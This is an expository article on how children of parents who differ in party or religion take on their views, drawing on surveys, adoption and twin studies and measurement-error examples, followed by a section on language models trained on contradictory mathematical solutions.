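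## How mixed homes raise children, and effects beyond party and faith

A Catholic mother and a Protestant father might raise their child in only one of the two faiths, teach both, leave the choice for later, or hardly mention religion. A survey that records only the parents' affiliations will put all these homes in the same category, although they give children very different examples to copy.

Some couples agree on how to raise their children before they marry, while others don't think about it until they have a child. *Parents' Religious Heterogamy and Children's Well-Being* (Petts and Knoester, 2007) cites studies of Jewish intermarriage in which religious differences sometimes became an issue only when the couple had a child. Even parents without strong beliefs often wanted to pass on their own traditions.

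It is hard to say how common each approach is. Pew Research Center asked parents about their child's religious upbringing, but its published figures combine children raised in one religion with those raised in several. Answers also depend on which parent responds, since non-religious partners are much more likely than religious ones to say the child is being raised without a religion.

### When one parent gives way

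Adults' memories of childhood suggest that when parents differ in religion, one often takes charge of the children's religious upbringing. In Pew's 2015 survey, 46% of people whose parents had two different religions said their mother was mainly responsible, 7% named their father, and 41% said both parents were equally responsible. Among people with only one parent who had a religion, 66% said that parent was mainly responsible and 3% named the other.

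If a Protestant father keeps his religion entirely to himself and the mother is Catholic, their child sees roughly what a single Catholic mother's child sees. Single Catholic parents pass on Catholicism almost as often as two Catholic parents do, so this mixed couple should too.

This kind of giving way wouldn't show up in the totals. In the invented country, suppose the Red parent never mentions politics in half of the Blue–Red homes, and the Blue parent never does in the other half. If each home then works like a matched one, the first half will produce 70% Blue children, 10% Red and 20% neither, and the second half will produce 10% Blue, 70% Red and 20% neither. Together that makes 40% Blue, 40% Red and 20% neither, which is the additive baseline. A result that matches the baseline therefore doesn't show that both parents influenced each child, because each child may have heard about politics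 from only one of them.

Most parents who let the other take the lead still seem to influence their children, though. In homes with one Protestant and one non-religious parent, 56% of the children are Protestant as adults, almost exactly what the baseline predicts if neither parent gives way. The figure would be about 71% if two-thirds of these homes worked like homes with two Protestant parents, because the Protestant was in charge, and the rest followed the baseline. A father who stays in bed on Sunday mornings shows his children that an adult can do without church, even if he has no say in their religious education.

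Other parents adopt their partner's religion. Petts and Knoester followed 890 American couples from the late 1980s to the early 1990s. Among those who began with different religions (leaving aside couples from two kinds of Protestantism), 27% shared one by the second interview. Some may just have described themselves differently the second time, but a survey that first reached these couples later would count them all as matched.

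### Prayer, scripture and Sunday school

Pew Research Center also asked married parents what they do with their children.

| Activity | Both have the same religion | Two different religions | One religious, one not | Neither religious |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pray or read scripture with children | 77% | 60% | 43% | 18% |
| Send children to religious education | 70% | 52% | 38% | 16% |
| Usually attend services with children | 83% | 72% | 43% | 19% |
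| Do volunteer work with children | 53% | 46% | 45% | 36% |

Parents in religious–non-religious marriages fall close to the midpoint between the two kinds of matched couple. Their figure is 43% for prayer and scripture, against a midpoint of 47.5%, and 38% for religious education, against a midpoint of 43%. Couples with two religions fall 17 points below same-religion couples on prayer and 18 on religious education, even though both partners are religious. Catholic parents pray with their children less than Protestant parents do (64% against 79%), so a different mix of religions could account for a few of those points.

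Adult affiliation has the same pattern, with a sizeable extra loss for children whose parents have different religions and very little for children of one religious and one non-religious parent. Two-religion couples may do less because they can't agree on which prayers to say. But people with a spouse of another religion are also less devout. Among married Catholics, 70% of those with a Catholic spouse are highly religious by Pew's measure, compared with 56% of those whose spouse has another religion.

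In these figures, non-religious parents show the clearest signs of accommodating their spouse. Among those whose spouse is also non-religious, 18% pray or read scripture with their children, compared with 33% of those whose spouse is religious. The second group is hardly any more religious, with 13% scoring as highly religious compared with 9% of the first, so some of them evidently join in for the family's sake. Religious parents are less likely to pray or read scripture with their children if their spouse is non-religious (54%) than if their spouse shares their religion (77%).

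### When nobody brings it up

Open conflict over religion seems to be rare. Among people whose parents had different religions, 73% told Pew that their parents disagreed about religion little or not at all, compared with 85% of those whose parents shared a religion. The low level of disagreement could mean that the parents got along well, that neither cared much about religion, or that they had learned to avoid the subject. Couples of different religions talk about religion less, with 62% discussing it a lot or some, compared with 78% of same-religion couples.

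Silence differs from giving way because it weakens both parents' influence. A child who hears nothing from either parent has to look elsewhere, as in Bisin and Verdier's model. Pew's figures for people with a single religious background suggest how large the effect is. Among those with an exclusively Protestant background, 89% are still Protestant if their parents talked about religion a lot, and 67% if they talked about it little or never. Among those with an exclusively Catholic background, the figures are 69% and 48%. Even quiet parents often pass on their religion, perhaps because their children still see them go to church.

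A minority of homes where the parents never discuss politics could produce a fair amount of extra loss. Suppose that 60% of Blue–Red couples settle on one parent's party, half of them on each, and that 20% of their children end up with neither party. The other 40% of couples never discuss politics, and their children copy outsiders, of whom 25% are Blue, 25% Red and 50% neither. Overall, 34% of the children will be Blue, 34% Red and 32% neither. The loss is 12 points higher than if every couple had settled on a party, and all of the extra loss comes from the silent homes.

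The newspaper report *How the Trump Era Has Strained, and Strengthened, Politically Mixed Marriages* cites a survey in which most people who disagreed with their partner about politics avoided the topic. But many couples who agree don't discuss politics with their children either. In More in Common's *How do parents talk about politics with their kids?*, most parents of children under seven said they didn't talk to them about political or social issues, usually because the children were too young.

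Parents who talk about politics at home may also lose some of their advantage in passing on their views as their children get older. *Why Does the Apple Fall Far from the Tree?* (2013) found that children are more likely to adopt their parents' politics if politics matters to the parents. These children also tend to become politically engaged adults, which makes them more likely to abandon the family's views later. A comparison of 18-year-olds could therefore overstate the long-term effect of not discussing politics at home.

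### Do the children lose interest in politics?

The cross-pressure hypothesis implies that disagreement at home puts people off politics. The largest body of evidence for it concerns spouses, not children. Hersh and Ghitza compared turnout among registered voters in their 18.3 million couples, adjusting for age, race, gender and state. The differences below are for someone who would otherwise have a 50% chance of voting in the 2014 general election.

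| Voter | Spouse is an independent | Spouse is in the opposing party |
|---|---|---|
| Democrat | 8 points less likely to vote | 3 points less likely |
| Republican | 11 points less likely to vote | 9 points less likely |

Each figure is relative to people whose spouse shares their party. An independent spouse makes a bigger difference to turnout than a spouse from the opposing party, especially for Democrats. The reverse would be expected if conflict were keeping these voters at home. A possible explanation is that independents vote less often, so their spouses are more likely to live with someone who isn't going to the polls.

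In states with closed primaries, where independents can't vote, Democrats with an independent spouse were 18 points less likely to vote in the 2014 primary. The gap was 8 points in states with open primaries. Hersh and Ghitza suggest that people may not want to go to the polling place alone, or that campaigns may concentrate on homes with two eligible voters. They make no causal claim, and they suspect that less political people are also more willing to marry outside their party.

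A 2012 experiment in Britain had different results. Foos and de Rooij (2016, *All in the Family*) randomly divided households on a voter list into three groups. Labour Party volunteers phoned one voter in each household in the first two groups and encouraged them to vote, using a much more partisan message for the second group. The third group got no call. The researchers then checked whether *other* people in the household had voted.

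The calls raised turnout among the other people in the household at least as much in homes that supported rival parties as in homes that supported the same one. In the rival homes, the more partisan message had an even larger effect. If people in these homes avoided politics to keep the peace, they should not have passed the message on. Foos and de Rooij can't tell whether the message persuaded the others to vote or whether they voted to cancel out the vote of the person called. Foos and de Rooij assigned the calls at random, but they could not assign which households disagreed, so other differences between the two kinds of home could explain the contrast.

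Neither study looks at children separately. Fitzgerald and Curtis did so in 2012, using household panels (repeated surveys of the same families) from Germany, Britain and Switzerland. According to Smith and Wang's summary, German and Swiss children whose parents differed politically were 2 to 3 percent more interested in politics than children whose parents agreed. The link was stronger where elections were less competitive, particularly under proportional representation. The summary gives neither a margin of error nor a figure for Britain. The difference is too small to matter much in practice, but it is in the opposite direction from apathy.

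The best argument that mixed homes cause apathy is that an average like this combines children who react in opposite ways. Testa, Hibbing and Ritchie (2014) describe research by the political scientist Diana Mutz, who found that people who dislike conflict take less part in politics the more disagreement they encounter. A child who hates rows might withdraw from politics while a sister who enjoys them becomes more interested, and the two effects would cancel out in the average. This is plausible, but to test it a study would need to measure how children feel about conflict as well as what their parents think.

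Lower turnout among parents could also affect children even without any sense of conflict. Smith and Wang cite an American study that linked families to voter files and found a strong correlation between parents' and children's turnout. If mixed couples vote less, their children may follow their example.

### Well-being, drink and drugs

Petts and Knoester used parents' religions from the first interviews in 1987–88 and interviews about five years later with one child per family, then aged 10 to 23. They found no link between differences in the parents' religion and the child's self-esteem, satisfaction with life or school grades. Children whose parents belonged to different kinds of Protestantism also did not differ from those with same-faith parents in alcohol or drug use.

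Children in the other mixed families did differ from those with same-faith parents. If the parents had two different religions, the odds that the child had smoked marijuana in the past month were about three times as high. The odds of underage drinking were about twice as high in these families, and slightly higher again (2.27 times) where one parent had no religion. The differences are smaller in percentages than the odds ratios suggest. If 25% of children with same-faith parents drank, odds 2.27 times as high would mean that 43% of children with one non-religious parent did. Marijuana use was rare, at 6% of the whole sample, so the result for two-religion families probably depends on about a dozen young people.

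Once Petts and Knoester allowed for how often the parents attended services, children with one non-religious parent were no more likely to drink than those with same-faith parents. One parent's absence from church may have half the effect of two parents' absence. Attendance explained almost none of the extra drinking in two-religion families, however. Couples with one non-religious partner also argued more about things like money and housework, but adjusting for this made no difference to the results, so quarrelling doesn't seem to explain them.

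In these figures, the odds of marijuana use in families that kept two religions were about five times those in same-faith families. For families that came to share one religion, the estimates imply odds only about 1.4 times as high as in same-faith families. But the difference between the two groups could be due to chance, and for drinking it ran in the opposite direction.

A later study of low-income families by Petts, reported by Live Science, found that children were less likely to act out if both parents were enthusiastic about attending services. Strong convictions in only one parent could be associated with lower well-being if the church disapproved of the family's living arrangements. In that situation, the second parent's agreement might have more than an additive effect, but the families were unusual, which limits how far the result applies.

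Recent research has looked more at disagreement between parents and children. *Intrafamilial political discordance impacts familial and psychological well-being through reduced positive communication* (2026), a study of 586 people in Hong Kong, links political differences between parent and child to lower well-being and attributes this to less positive communication. A child whose parents differ politically may well disagree with at least one of them, but the study doesn't compare matched and mixed couples.

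### Are the children more open-minded?

Petts and Knoester cite a 1984 book on intermarriage for the view that interfaith families are more tolerant and respectful of others. They suggest that this benefit may offset the drawbacks, which would explain why self-esteem and grades were no lower. The survey did not measure tolerance, so this explanation is a guess. In an interview quoted by Jewish Journal, one of the two said he suspected that a mixed upbringing might be good for children in some ways.

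The research on adults is mixed. In the studies by Mutz that Testa and colleagues describe, people who dislike conflict did not become more tolerant as they encountered more disagreement. Growing up with two religions could therefore make some children more open-minded but only make others uncomfortable.

Even if children of mixed couples did turn out more tolerant, their parents' disagreement might not be the cause. People who marry across religious or party lines are probably more tolerant than average to begin with. A Catholic and a Protestant who both believe in respecting other people's faiths agree on tolerance despite their different religions, and they may pass that tolerance on just as other parents pass on attitudes they share.

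## Checking whether disagreement itself is the cause

People who marry across party or religious lines differ from other people before they have any children. Their children might have differed from them just as often if each parent had married someone like-minded. Parents also pass on genes, survey data contain errors about who supports what, and children sometimes persuade their parents. All of these can affect how often children match their parents, but they can explain an extra loss in mixed homes only if they make those homes differ from the average of the two kinds of matched home. Genes, for example, mostly don't have that effect.

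### Weak commitment before the wedding

If selection is the explanation, children of mixed couples should turn out like children of matched couples whose commitment to their party or religion was just as weak before they married. To check this, researchers would have to measure each partner's commitment at that time.

English christenings show why the order of events matters. Nearly all parents used to have their children christened, so most religiously mixed couples must have done so too. According to *Intermarriage and the demography of secularization* (Voas, 2003), christening had become optional by the end of the Second World War, and it was mainly parents with matching religious identities who still chose it. Weak commitment could explain this, because lukewarm parents no longer had to follow the custom. Disagreement could also explain it, because couples who couldn't decide between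 two churches could now choose neither.

Voas also found that people tend to lose their affiliation after marrying someone from a different religious background, though the United States differs from Europe on this. That counts somewhat against selection, since these people still had a religion when they married. But people can keep a religious label for years after they stop caring about it, and may drop it only when they marry.

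Comparing places could help. In a town where 95% of people are Catholic, a Catholic who marries a Protestant has passed over many Catholics. Where only 30% are Catholic, even a fairly devout Catholic may marry out because most of the people she meets aren't Catholic. If selection causes the extra loss, the loss should be smaller in the second town, where mixed couples are less unusual. Voas suggests that affiliation may fall fastest where religious diversity is greatest, but diverse places also have more mixed couples, so affiliation could fall faster there even if each couple lost less.

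Bisin and colleagues fitted a model to American marriages that covers both the choice of spouse and the upbringing of children. The model lets the desire for children of one's own faith differ between Protestants, Catholics and Jews, but not among members of the same faith. It therefore assumes that a Catholic who marries a Protestant wants Catholic children as much as one who marries a Catholic. If Catholics who marry Protestants actually care less, the model will count that earlier difference as an effect of the mixed marriage.

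### When a control removes too much

Researchers often deal with selection by comparing mixed and matched couples who are equally religious. Whether this works depends on when they measure religiosity. Religious commitment before the wedding affects both whom people marry and what their children become, so it is a *confounder* and researchers should adjust for it. Churchgoing during the child's upbringing may be part of the *mechanism* through which disagreement affects the child, so adjusting for it could remove some of the effect they want to measure.

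Suppose 60% of same-religion couples attended services weekly before they married and still do. Among mixed-religion couples, 40% attended weekly before marrying, but a quarter of those stopped because they couldn't agree on a church, so 30% still attend weekly. In both groups, 80% of weekly attenders' children stay religious, compared with 50% of other couples' children.

Same religion: 0.6 × 80% + 0.4 × 50% = 68%

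Two religions: 0.3 × 80% + 0.7 × 50% = 59%

Without the arguments about church, the second figure would have been 62%, so selection accounts for 6 of the 9 points and disagreement for 3. A researcher who adjusts for attendance before marriage gets the correct 3 points. One who adjusts for attendance during childhood finds no gap, and might wrongly conclude that disagreement had no effect.

*Religious Heterogamy and the Intergenerational Transmission of Religion* adjusted for attendance during childhood, which removed the gap for two-religion homes. This adjustment could even make mixed homes look better at passing on religion than they are, because couples who attend weekly despite belonging to different churches are probably more devout than the average couple who attend weekly.

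### Genes and shared surroundings

Children get half of their genes from each parent. If the effects of genes that influence a political disposition add up, children of parents who differ will on average fall midway between the children of the two kinds of matched couple. The additive baseline predicts the same result, so genes can produce a large gap in match rates without any extra loss from disagreement itself. Genes are a bigger problem for the idea that parents influence their children, because a daughter may resemble her mother through shared genes, regardless of what her mother said or did.

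Adoption studies can help separate the effects of genes from those of upbringing, because adopted children share a home with their parents but not their genes. Any resemblance between them should therefore come from upbringing, unless agencies place children with parents who resemble their birth parents. In *Parent Contributions to the Development of Political Attitudes*, Willoughby and colleagues (2021) studied 394 adoptive and biological families whose children were over 30. For most of the seven attitudes they measured, they found evidence of both genetic and non-genetic transmission from both parents. Genetic effects were largest for religiousness and social liberalism, while the parental environment mattered most for political orientation and egalitarianism.

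This is good evidence that parents' influence on political attitudes can last well beyond adolescence. Religiousness also differs from affiliation, because a child might inherit a disposition to be devout, but hardly one to be Catholic instead of Lutheran.

The study estimates what each parent contributes but does not test whether agreement between them adds anything further. Researchers could test this by comparing adopted children whose parents agree with those whose parents disagree. If half of the 394 families were adoptive and the parents disagreed in a quarter of those, the comparison would include only about 50 adoptive families with disagreeing parents.

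The Swedish study *Prebirth factors, postbirth factors and voting* comes a little closer. It found that adopted children were more likely to vote if their biological parents voted, and also if their adoptive parents did. The adoptive home made more difference when the biological mother was a non-voter. When both influences favoured voting, their combined effect was therefore smaller than the sum of their separate effects, whereas it would have been larger if agreement had added an effect of its own. But the biological mother wasn't in the home, so the result is weak evidence about children who see two parents disagree.

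Researchers still dispute how much the home matters for political activity. Oskarsson, Dawes and Lindgren (2017), in *It Runs in the Family*, found that biological and adoptive parents had about equally large effects on whether Swedish adoptees stood for political office. By contrast, *On the genetic and environmental sources of social and political participation*, a study of twins and their families, found that parental environments had virtually no effect on participation. It notes that the adoption studies covered different ages, countries and kinds of activity.

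Twin studies treat agreement between parents mainly as a source of error. According to a scientific review quoted in the magazine Discover, long-term partners correlate at 0.65 to 0.71 on political ideology, higher than on almost any other trait. When spouses are genetically alike, their fraternal twins share more than the usual half of the relevant genes. Suppose identical twins correlate at 0.6 on some attitude and fraternal twins at 0.4. If fraternal twins share half the relevant genes, the standard calculation attributes 40% of the variation to genes and 20% to the shared home. If they share 60%, the figures become 50% and 10%.

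Hatemi, Hibbing and colleagues added parents and other siblings to the usual twin data in *Not by Twins Alone*, partly to correct for this. A newer German project, described in PsyPost's *Family environments shape authoritarian traits differently than dominance*, covers 1,440 families of twins, siblings and parents. A model fitted to this kind of data could include a term for how far apart the parents are. None of these adoption and twin studies directly tests whether two parents who agree have more effect than would be expected from their separate contributions.

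Like-minded couples may also live among like-minded neighbours. This too averages out if Blue couples live in Blue areas, Red couples in Red areas and mixed couples in evenly divided ones. Neighbourhoods would cause extra loss only if mixed couples lived in places where third outcomes were more common than in the areas where either kind of matched couple lived, such as big cities where few people are religious. Social background seems to be a weak alternative explanation, at least for politics, since Jennings and colleagues report that children's politics reflected their parents' politics much more than their parents' social and economic status.

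### Mistakes in recording the parents

Errors matter more when a study needs both parents' positions, because one mistake is enough to put a home in the wrong group. Take a country where every parent is Blue or Red, each party has half the parents, and 75% of couples agree. A survey records each parent's party correctly 90% of the time, and the errors are independent. Among 100 homes, it will find:

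| True position | Recorded as matched | Recorded as mixed |
|---|---|---|
| 75 matched homes | 61.5 | 13.5 |
| 25 mixed homes | 4.5 | 20.5 |
| Total | 66 | 34 |

A matched home looks mixed when the survey records exactly one parent incorrectly, which happens in 18% of cases (0.9 × 0.1 × 2). There are three times as many matched homes as mixed ones, so of every 100 homes, 34 are recorded as mixed, and 13.5 of those (about 40%) are really matched. Only 7% of the homes recorded as matched are really mixed.

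Now suppose that 70% of children in matched homes support their parents' party, 10% the other party and 20% neither. In mixed homes, 30% support each party and 40% neither, so the true share supporting neither is 20 points higher than in matched homes. The survey will show 21% supporting neither party in its matched group and 32% in its mixed group, a difference of only 11 points. The true share of children who support a given parent's party is 70% in matched homes and 30% in mixed ones, but the survey will show about 67% and 34%, shrinking the gap from 40 points to 33.

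If there is no extra loss, errors of this kind won't make one appear in this example, because 20% of children support neither party whichever group the survey puts them in. Errors can make one appear when some parents are independents. If a survey wrongly lists an independent father as Red and his wife is Blue, their independent daughter will count as a third outcome even though she has followed her father.

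Jennings and colleagues note that when Russell Dalton corrected the original Michigan data in 1980 to account for unreliable answers, parents and children appeared to agree more. His correction covered parents and children in general, so it doesn't show how much these errors hid in homes where the parents disagreed. But studies that found little or no extra loss from disagreement are weaker evidence than they seem if they relied on one answer from each parent.

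### Children who see their own party in their parents

When children report their parents' parties, their mistakes may not be independent. Some children *project*, meaning they assume that their parents agree with them, and this can make the difference between matched and mixed homes look larger than it is.

If there were no extra loss in the same 75 matched and 25 mixed homes, 20% of children in each group would support neither party. But suppose that in five of the mixed homes, a child who supports one parent's party wrongly says that both parents support it. Those five homes would move into the matched group and all count as successes. Five of the children in the 20 remaining mixed homes, or 25%, would support neither party, compared with just under 19% in the enlarged matched group. The survey would therefore show a false extra loss of about 6 points in mixed homes.

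Projection can also work the other way. If a Red child of two Blue parents says that one parent is Red, the home is counted as mixed and the child appears to have followed a parent.

Americans are often wrong about their parents' parties. *Accounting for the Child in the Transmission of Party Identification* (Ojeda and Hatemi, 2015) used a 1988 survey in which parents and their mostly adult children each reported their own party, and the children also reported their parents'. Three in ten children were wrong about their mother's party, and slightly more were wrong about their father's. In a second survey, from 2006 and 2008, a third were wrong about their mother's. Only 46% to 49% of children both knew a parent's party and shared it.

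Among those who were wrong about their mother's party, 61% attributed their own party to her. Choosing at random between the two wrong answers would have produced a figure of 50% at most. The excess fits projection, but it also fits Ojeda and Hatemi's explanation that children adopt whatever they believe their parents support. Some mothers may also have ticked the wrong box.

Projection is unlikely to be the full explanation. In the second survey, children who had heard more political talk at home were better at identifying their mother's party but no more likely to adopt the party they attributed to her. If children were only assigning their own party to their mothers, political talk shouldn't have made them more accurate. *The role of child perception and motivation in political socialization* (2021) similarly found that children in more political families perceived their parents' values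 more accurately but were no more motivated to adopt them.

Disagreement between parents seems to make it harder for children to identify each parent's party. The correlation between a mother's party and what her child believed it to be was 0.76 when the parents agreed and 0.47 when they differed. For fathers, it fell from 0.77 to 0.38. Ojeda and Hatemi suggest that the children of differing parents get less consistent information, or that their parents avoid the subject. Recording errors probably contribute too, because they are more common in the mixed group. In the 90% example, the survey records the mother's party incorrectly in 21% of the homes it lists as mixed and 5% of those it lists as matched. Wherever the survey is wrong, a child who knew the mother's real party would appear mistaken.

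The correlation between a parent's party and the child's was 0.48 when the parents agreed. When they differed, it was 0.21 for mothers and 0.09 for fathers. If the two parents' influences simply added together, the correlation would still fall to somewhere between 0.1 and 0.2, because the other parent would be pulling the child the opposite way.

Projection could explain some of the extra loss in surveys that rely on children's reports. The 4.6-point loss among Dutch pupils would disappear if about one in six of those who followed one of two differing parents had wrongly named the same party for both. Projection would fully explain Pew's 13-point loss in Protestant–Catholic homes only if nearly half of the people who had kept one parent's religion were wrong about the other's. That seems far too many, since most people know whether each parent was Protestant or Catholic.

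### Who influenced whom

A Blue daughter with a Blue mother may persuade her Red father to switch parties. A survey taken afterwards will show a matched home and a child who shares her parents' party. In the figures this looks the same as projection, although the father really has changed parties. Spouses can also convert each other, and children who grew up with two parties at home are then counted as coming from matched homes.

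The review quoted in Discover found that couples' similarity in ideology did not come from partners growing more alike, so most of it must already be there when couples form. This fits the American voter files, where couples agreed only slightly more after moving in together. The Belgian parents who switched to their spouse's party within a year may be an exception, but some may only appear to have switched because their party was recorded wrongly at first and correctly later.

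Maratia and Crocetti (2024), in *One way or another…or both*, looked for influence in both directions between parents and adolescents in northern Italy. They asked 809 adolescents, 545 fathers and 716 mothers about policies for integrating migrants twice, a year apart. Their model predicts each person's second answer from their own first answer and those of the others in the family. Fathers' attitudes predicted their children's later attitudes, but mothers' did not. When fathers were left-wing, influence ran in both directions. Fathers had more influence when adolescents felt well supported by them.

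The method is better than a single survey at showing whose views changed first, although something that affects fathers sooner than their children could produce the same result. The main model does not test whether parents who agree have more influence. The results also may not extend to parties, which people probably change less readily than their views on a particular policy.

Long panels have a different weakness. The Michigan project followed 636 parent-child pairs, 41% of the original number, from 1965 to 1997, but with only one parent in each pair. Jennings and colleagues found that on school prayer, school integration and business versus labour, the children's opinions came to resemble their parents' current opinions more than those their parents had held in 1965. Both generations may have been reacting to the same events, or the children may have influenced their parents. In PsyPost's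 *Most parents do not successfully transmit their political values to their children*, Hatemi calls studying children's influence on their parents a critical next step.

Researchers could separate these explanations with a panel study in which they questioned both partners before they had children, ideally before they married. From the child's early teens until about age 30, they would question the mother, father and child separately, and they would keep following families that broke up. Asking the same questions in each round would help identify errors, because a mistaken answer usually isn't repeated in the next round, while a real change of mind tends to last.

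The study would also have to be large. It would need about 2,700 triads at the end to have a four-in-five chance of detecting an extra loss of 5 points, assuming that a quarter of homes are mixed and 20% of children in matched homes have third outcomes. If families dropped out at the Michigan rate, the researchers would have to recruit about 6,500 triads.

### Ranking the explanations

Selection is the best-supported alternative explanation for why mixed couples pass on less to their children, at least for religion. Mixed couples are less devout, and when less devout parents share a faith, more of their children also leave it for another religion or none. Nobody has established how much of the difference in devotion existed before the wedding. The evidence for party is weaker and consists mostly of signs that people who marry across party lines are less political.

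Recording errors rank second. They certainly occur, but they are more likely to hide an extra loss than to create one, so they mainly weaken the studies that found no extra loss. Projection ranks third. Ojeda and Hatemi show that misperception is common, but they don't show its direction. Projection also can't explain the large loss in the American voter files, which use official registrations instead of children's reports. Mistakes about who belongs to which family might explain that loss.

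There is some evidence that children influence their parents and that spouses influence each other, but none that this happens often enough to explain the extra loss. Genes are the weakest explanation, even though there is strong evidence that they affect political and religious attitudes. To cause an extra loss, their effects would have to combine in some way other than adding up, and no adoption or twin study has shown that this happens when parents disagree.

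## Language models trained on contradictory statements

Researchers can train one copy of a language model on text that always gives the same answer to a question and another copy on text that gives two contradictory answers, then compare the results. Because they choose the text, the comparison isn't affected by who married whom, shared genes or faulty memories. Researchers can't run the same experiment on families, since a child can't be raised once by parents who agree and again by parents who don't.

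Suppose half of the training texts answer a question with A and half with B. A model trained only on the A texts will normally give A nearly all of the probability, and a model trained only on the B texts will do the same for B. Averaging the two models' probabilities gives 50% for each answer, which is the additive baseline. *Frequency matching*, in which a model gives each contradictory answer a probability equal to its share of the training texts, predicts the same result. If A appears in 80% of the texts, its expected probability rises to 80%. The number of texts giving each answer corresponds to each parent's weight in a family.

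A model can depart from this split in two ways. It may give one answer more probability than that answer's share of the texts, or it may give more probability than the baseline predicts to answers that appear in none of the texts.

### Mathematics with right and wrong answers

In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Krestnikov (2026) trained small models from scratch on 5,000 mathematics problems. Each problem appeared with two step-by-step solutions in English, one correct and one containing an error. In one version of the data, all the errors for each type of problem followed a single false rule, such as multiplying only the first term in a bracket, so that 3 × (2x + 5) becomes 6x + 5. In the other version, the errors were random, so a step that should give 2x + 15 might give 2x + 11.

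For each problem, Krestnikov then listed every wrong solution the error generator could have produced, and calculated the right solution's share of the total probability given to the right and wrong solutions. There were 12 possible wrong solutions on average with random errors, and only one with a consistent rule. A model that matches frequencies scores exactly 50% in both cases. The sizes in the table are numbers of parameters, the values a model learns in training.

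| Model size | Right answer's share, consistent false rule | Right answer's share, random errors |
|---|---|---|
| 3.5 million | 43.5% | 18.6% |
| 12 million | 45.8% | 31.6% |
| 26 million | 46.4% | 44.1% |
| 86 million | 48.8% | 59.0% |

When the false rule is consistent, the split between right and wrong answers is close to even. The right answer's share is slightly below half, mostly because longer text gets less probability and the wrong solutions were slightly shorter on average. Among problems whose solutions were equally long, the right answer's share was between 46.7% and 49.3%.

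With random errors, the right answer leads in the largest model, but by only 9 points. The smaller models are poor at the mathematics and spread probability over many wrong solutions, including ones absent from their training data, so their low figures don't show a preference for errors. In a related exercise, a model with 3.5 million parameters gave the right answer a probability of only 64.1%, even though its training data contained no errors.

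Krestnikov also tested larger models, with a different design, on problems they had not seen in training. Half of the training texts were correct, except in the top row.

| Training data | 418 million | 474 million | 1.12 billion | 2.16 billion | 3.08 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers only | 97.9% | 97.2% | 98.1% | 96.4% | 99.0% |
| Half random errors | 56.8% | 54.9% | 55.5% | 54.5% | 56.6% |
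| Half errors from one false rule | 50.2% | 49.9% | 49.5% | 50.7% | 49.3% |

Averaging predicts nearly all of the drop from about 98% to 50%. If a model trained only on the false rule learned it as well as the top row's models learned the right one, the baseline would be 50%. Every figure in the bottom row is less than one point from that.

### Answers that neither source gave

We can't tell from the near-perfect split whether a consistent false rule causes extra loss, because the only solutions listed are the right one and the wrong one, and their shares must add up to 100%. The transmission table had the same limitation for yes-or-no traits such as churchgoing.

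When the errors are random, a model can also favour a wrong solution that it never saw for that problem. In the model with 86 million parameters, the right solution got 77.6% of the probability when Krestnikov compared it only with the error in the training data. Its share of the probability on the full list was 59.0%, which implies that about 17% went to the error the model had seen and 24% to errors it had not. The last two figures are rough because they come from dividing averages.

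Krestnikov reports no model trained only on random errors, so it is unclear whether the 24% is extra loss. Such a model would probably produce many third outcomes too, because it couldn't work out a random error from the problem and would have to memorise each one. If it put 48% of its probability on errors it had never seen for that problem, and a model trained on right answers put almost none there, the baseline would be the average of the two, about 24%, and there would be no extra loss.

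### Why pairwise scores exaggerate

Researchers usually test for a preference for truth by pairing a right answer with one wrong answer and counting how often a model gives the right one more probability. By this measure, the model with 86 million parameters gave more probability to the right solution in 87.4% of pairs, which sounds far more impressive than a 59.0% share.

The right answer can win every comparison even when the model has only matched the frequencies in its training data, because the wrong answers divide the remaining probability among themselves. Suppose a model gives 50% to the right answer and spreads the other 50% evenly over ten wrong ones. The right answer then beats each wrong answer by 50% to 5%, although it is no more likely than all of them together.

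Krestnikov showed the effect directly by changing the number of false rules. With one false rule, a model with 3.5 million parameters preferred the right answer in 47.0% of pairs. With two false rules, chosen at random for each problem, it did so in 79.1%. The right answer's share of the probability hardly changed, from 47.9% to 47.8%.

When a model writes its own answer, it may also choose the right one only because the remaining probability is split among several wrong answers, none of them likely enough to be chosen instead. Among the models with 86 million parameters, those trained with random errors solved 52.8% of new problems, compared with 35.5% for those trained with a consistent false rule. People using the models would notice that difference, but it doesn't measure how much probability the right answers gained.

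### When false answers are in the majority

When 60% of the training texts followed a consistent false rule, a model with 3.5 million parameters preferred the false answer in 72% of pairs. At 80% of the texts, it did so in 90% of pairs. Each problem had only one false answer, so the model's preference could not be split among several false answers. However, these percentages count the pairs in which the model preferred the false answer, and don't measure how strongly it preferred it. A model that matched the training frequencies perfectly would give the false answer a probability of 60% or 80% in each pair, and would therefore prefer it in all of them.

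Right answers do better when the majority consists of random errors. With four random errors for every right answer, frequency matching would put the right answer at 20%. The model with 86 million parameters put it at 36.1%, although the advantage was smaller when Krestnikov compared only solutions of equal length. A lone consistent source can keep more influence than its share of the texts if the other sources all contradict one another. In a mixed home, by contrast, each parent usually has a fairly stable position.

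### What Krestnikov withdrew

The paper's title refers to an earlier explanation, based on compression. A model can store a consistent rule once and apply it everywhere, but it has to store random errors one at a time. If training favours whatever takes less space to store, a model should learn right answers more readily than random errors, but no more readily than an equally simple false rule. The advantage of right answers over a false system should grow as that system becomes more complicated.

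That last prediction failed. Krestnikov had cited the jump from one false rule to two as evidence for it, but vote-splitting caused the jump. In another experiment, a false rule depended on a table of 1, 4, 16 or 64 stored numbers. In the largest models tested, the right answer's share fell from 55.6% with one number to 51.3% with 64, instead of rising as predicted. Krestnikov therefore withdrew the claim that more complicated false systems lose more probability. Krestnikov also withdrew the claims that models prefer consistent errors to right answers and that the preference for right answers over random errors appears at every model size.

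Compression could still explain what is left, but the experiments don't measure it. Predictability seems to matter more than the amount a model has to store. In one set of larger models, the last digit of a number in the problem determined which of ten adjustments made the answer wrong. The models could partly learn this pattern, and the right answer's share fell to between 43% and 45%. The right answer still got more probability than the wrong answer the pattern produced. The low share could mean that the models had shifted toward the false system, or just that they predicted the right answer with less confidence.

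Consistent falsehoods don't always do as well as the truth, either. The 55.6% above comes from a single false rule, and nobody has explained why the right answer still did better. This may be partly because the rule made only the first multiplication wrong and left the later steps correct.

Most of the evidence comes from synthetic mathematics, where researchers can list every possible error. Krestnikov also trained models on Wikipedia paragraphs, half of them with names swapped consistently, so that every "France" became "Japan". The models preferred the true paragraph in 46% to 49% of pairs, which again suggests no preference for truth. The largest model in these experiments had 3.08 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading commercial models, about which Krestnikov makes no claims. Model design may also matter. An older design with 413 million parameters preferred right answers to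 random errors only 51.2% of the time, compared with 56.8% for a newer design of almost the same size.

### Two versions of one biography

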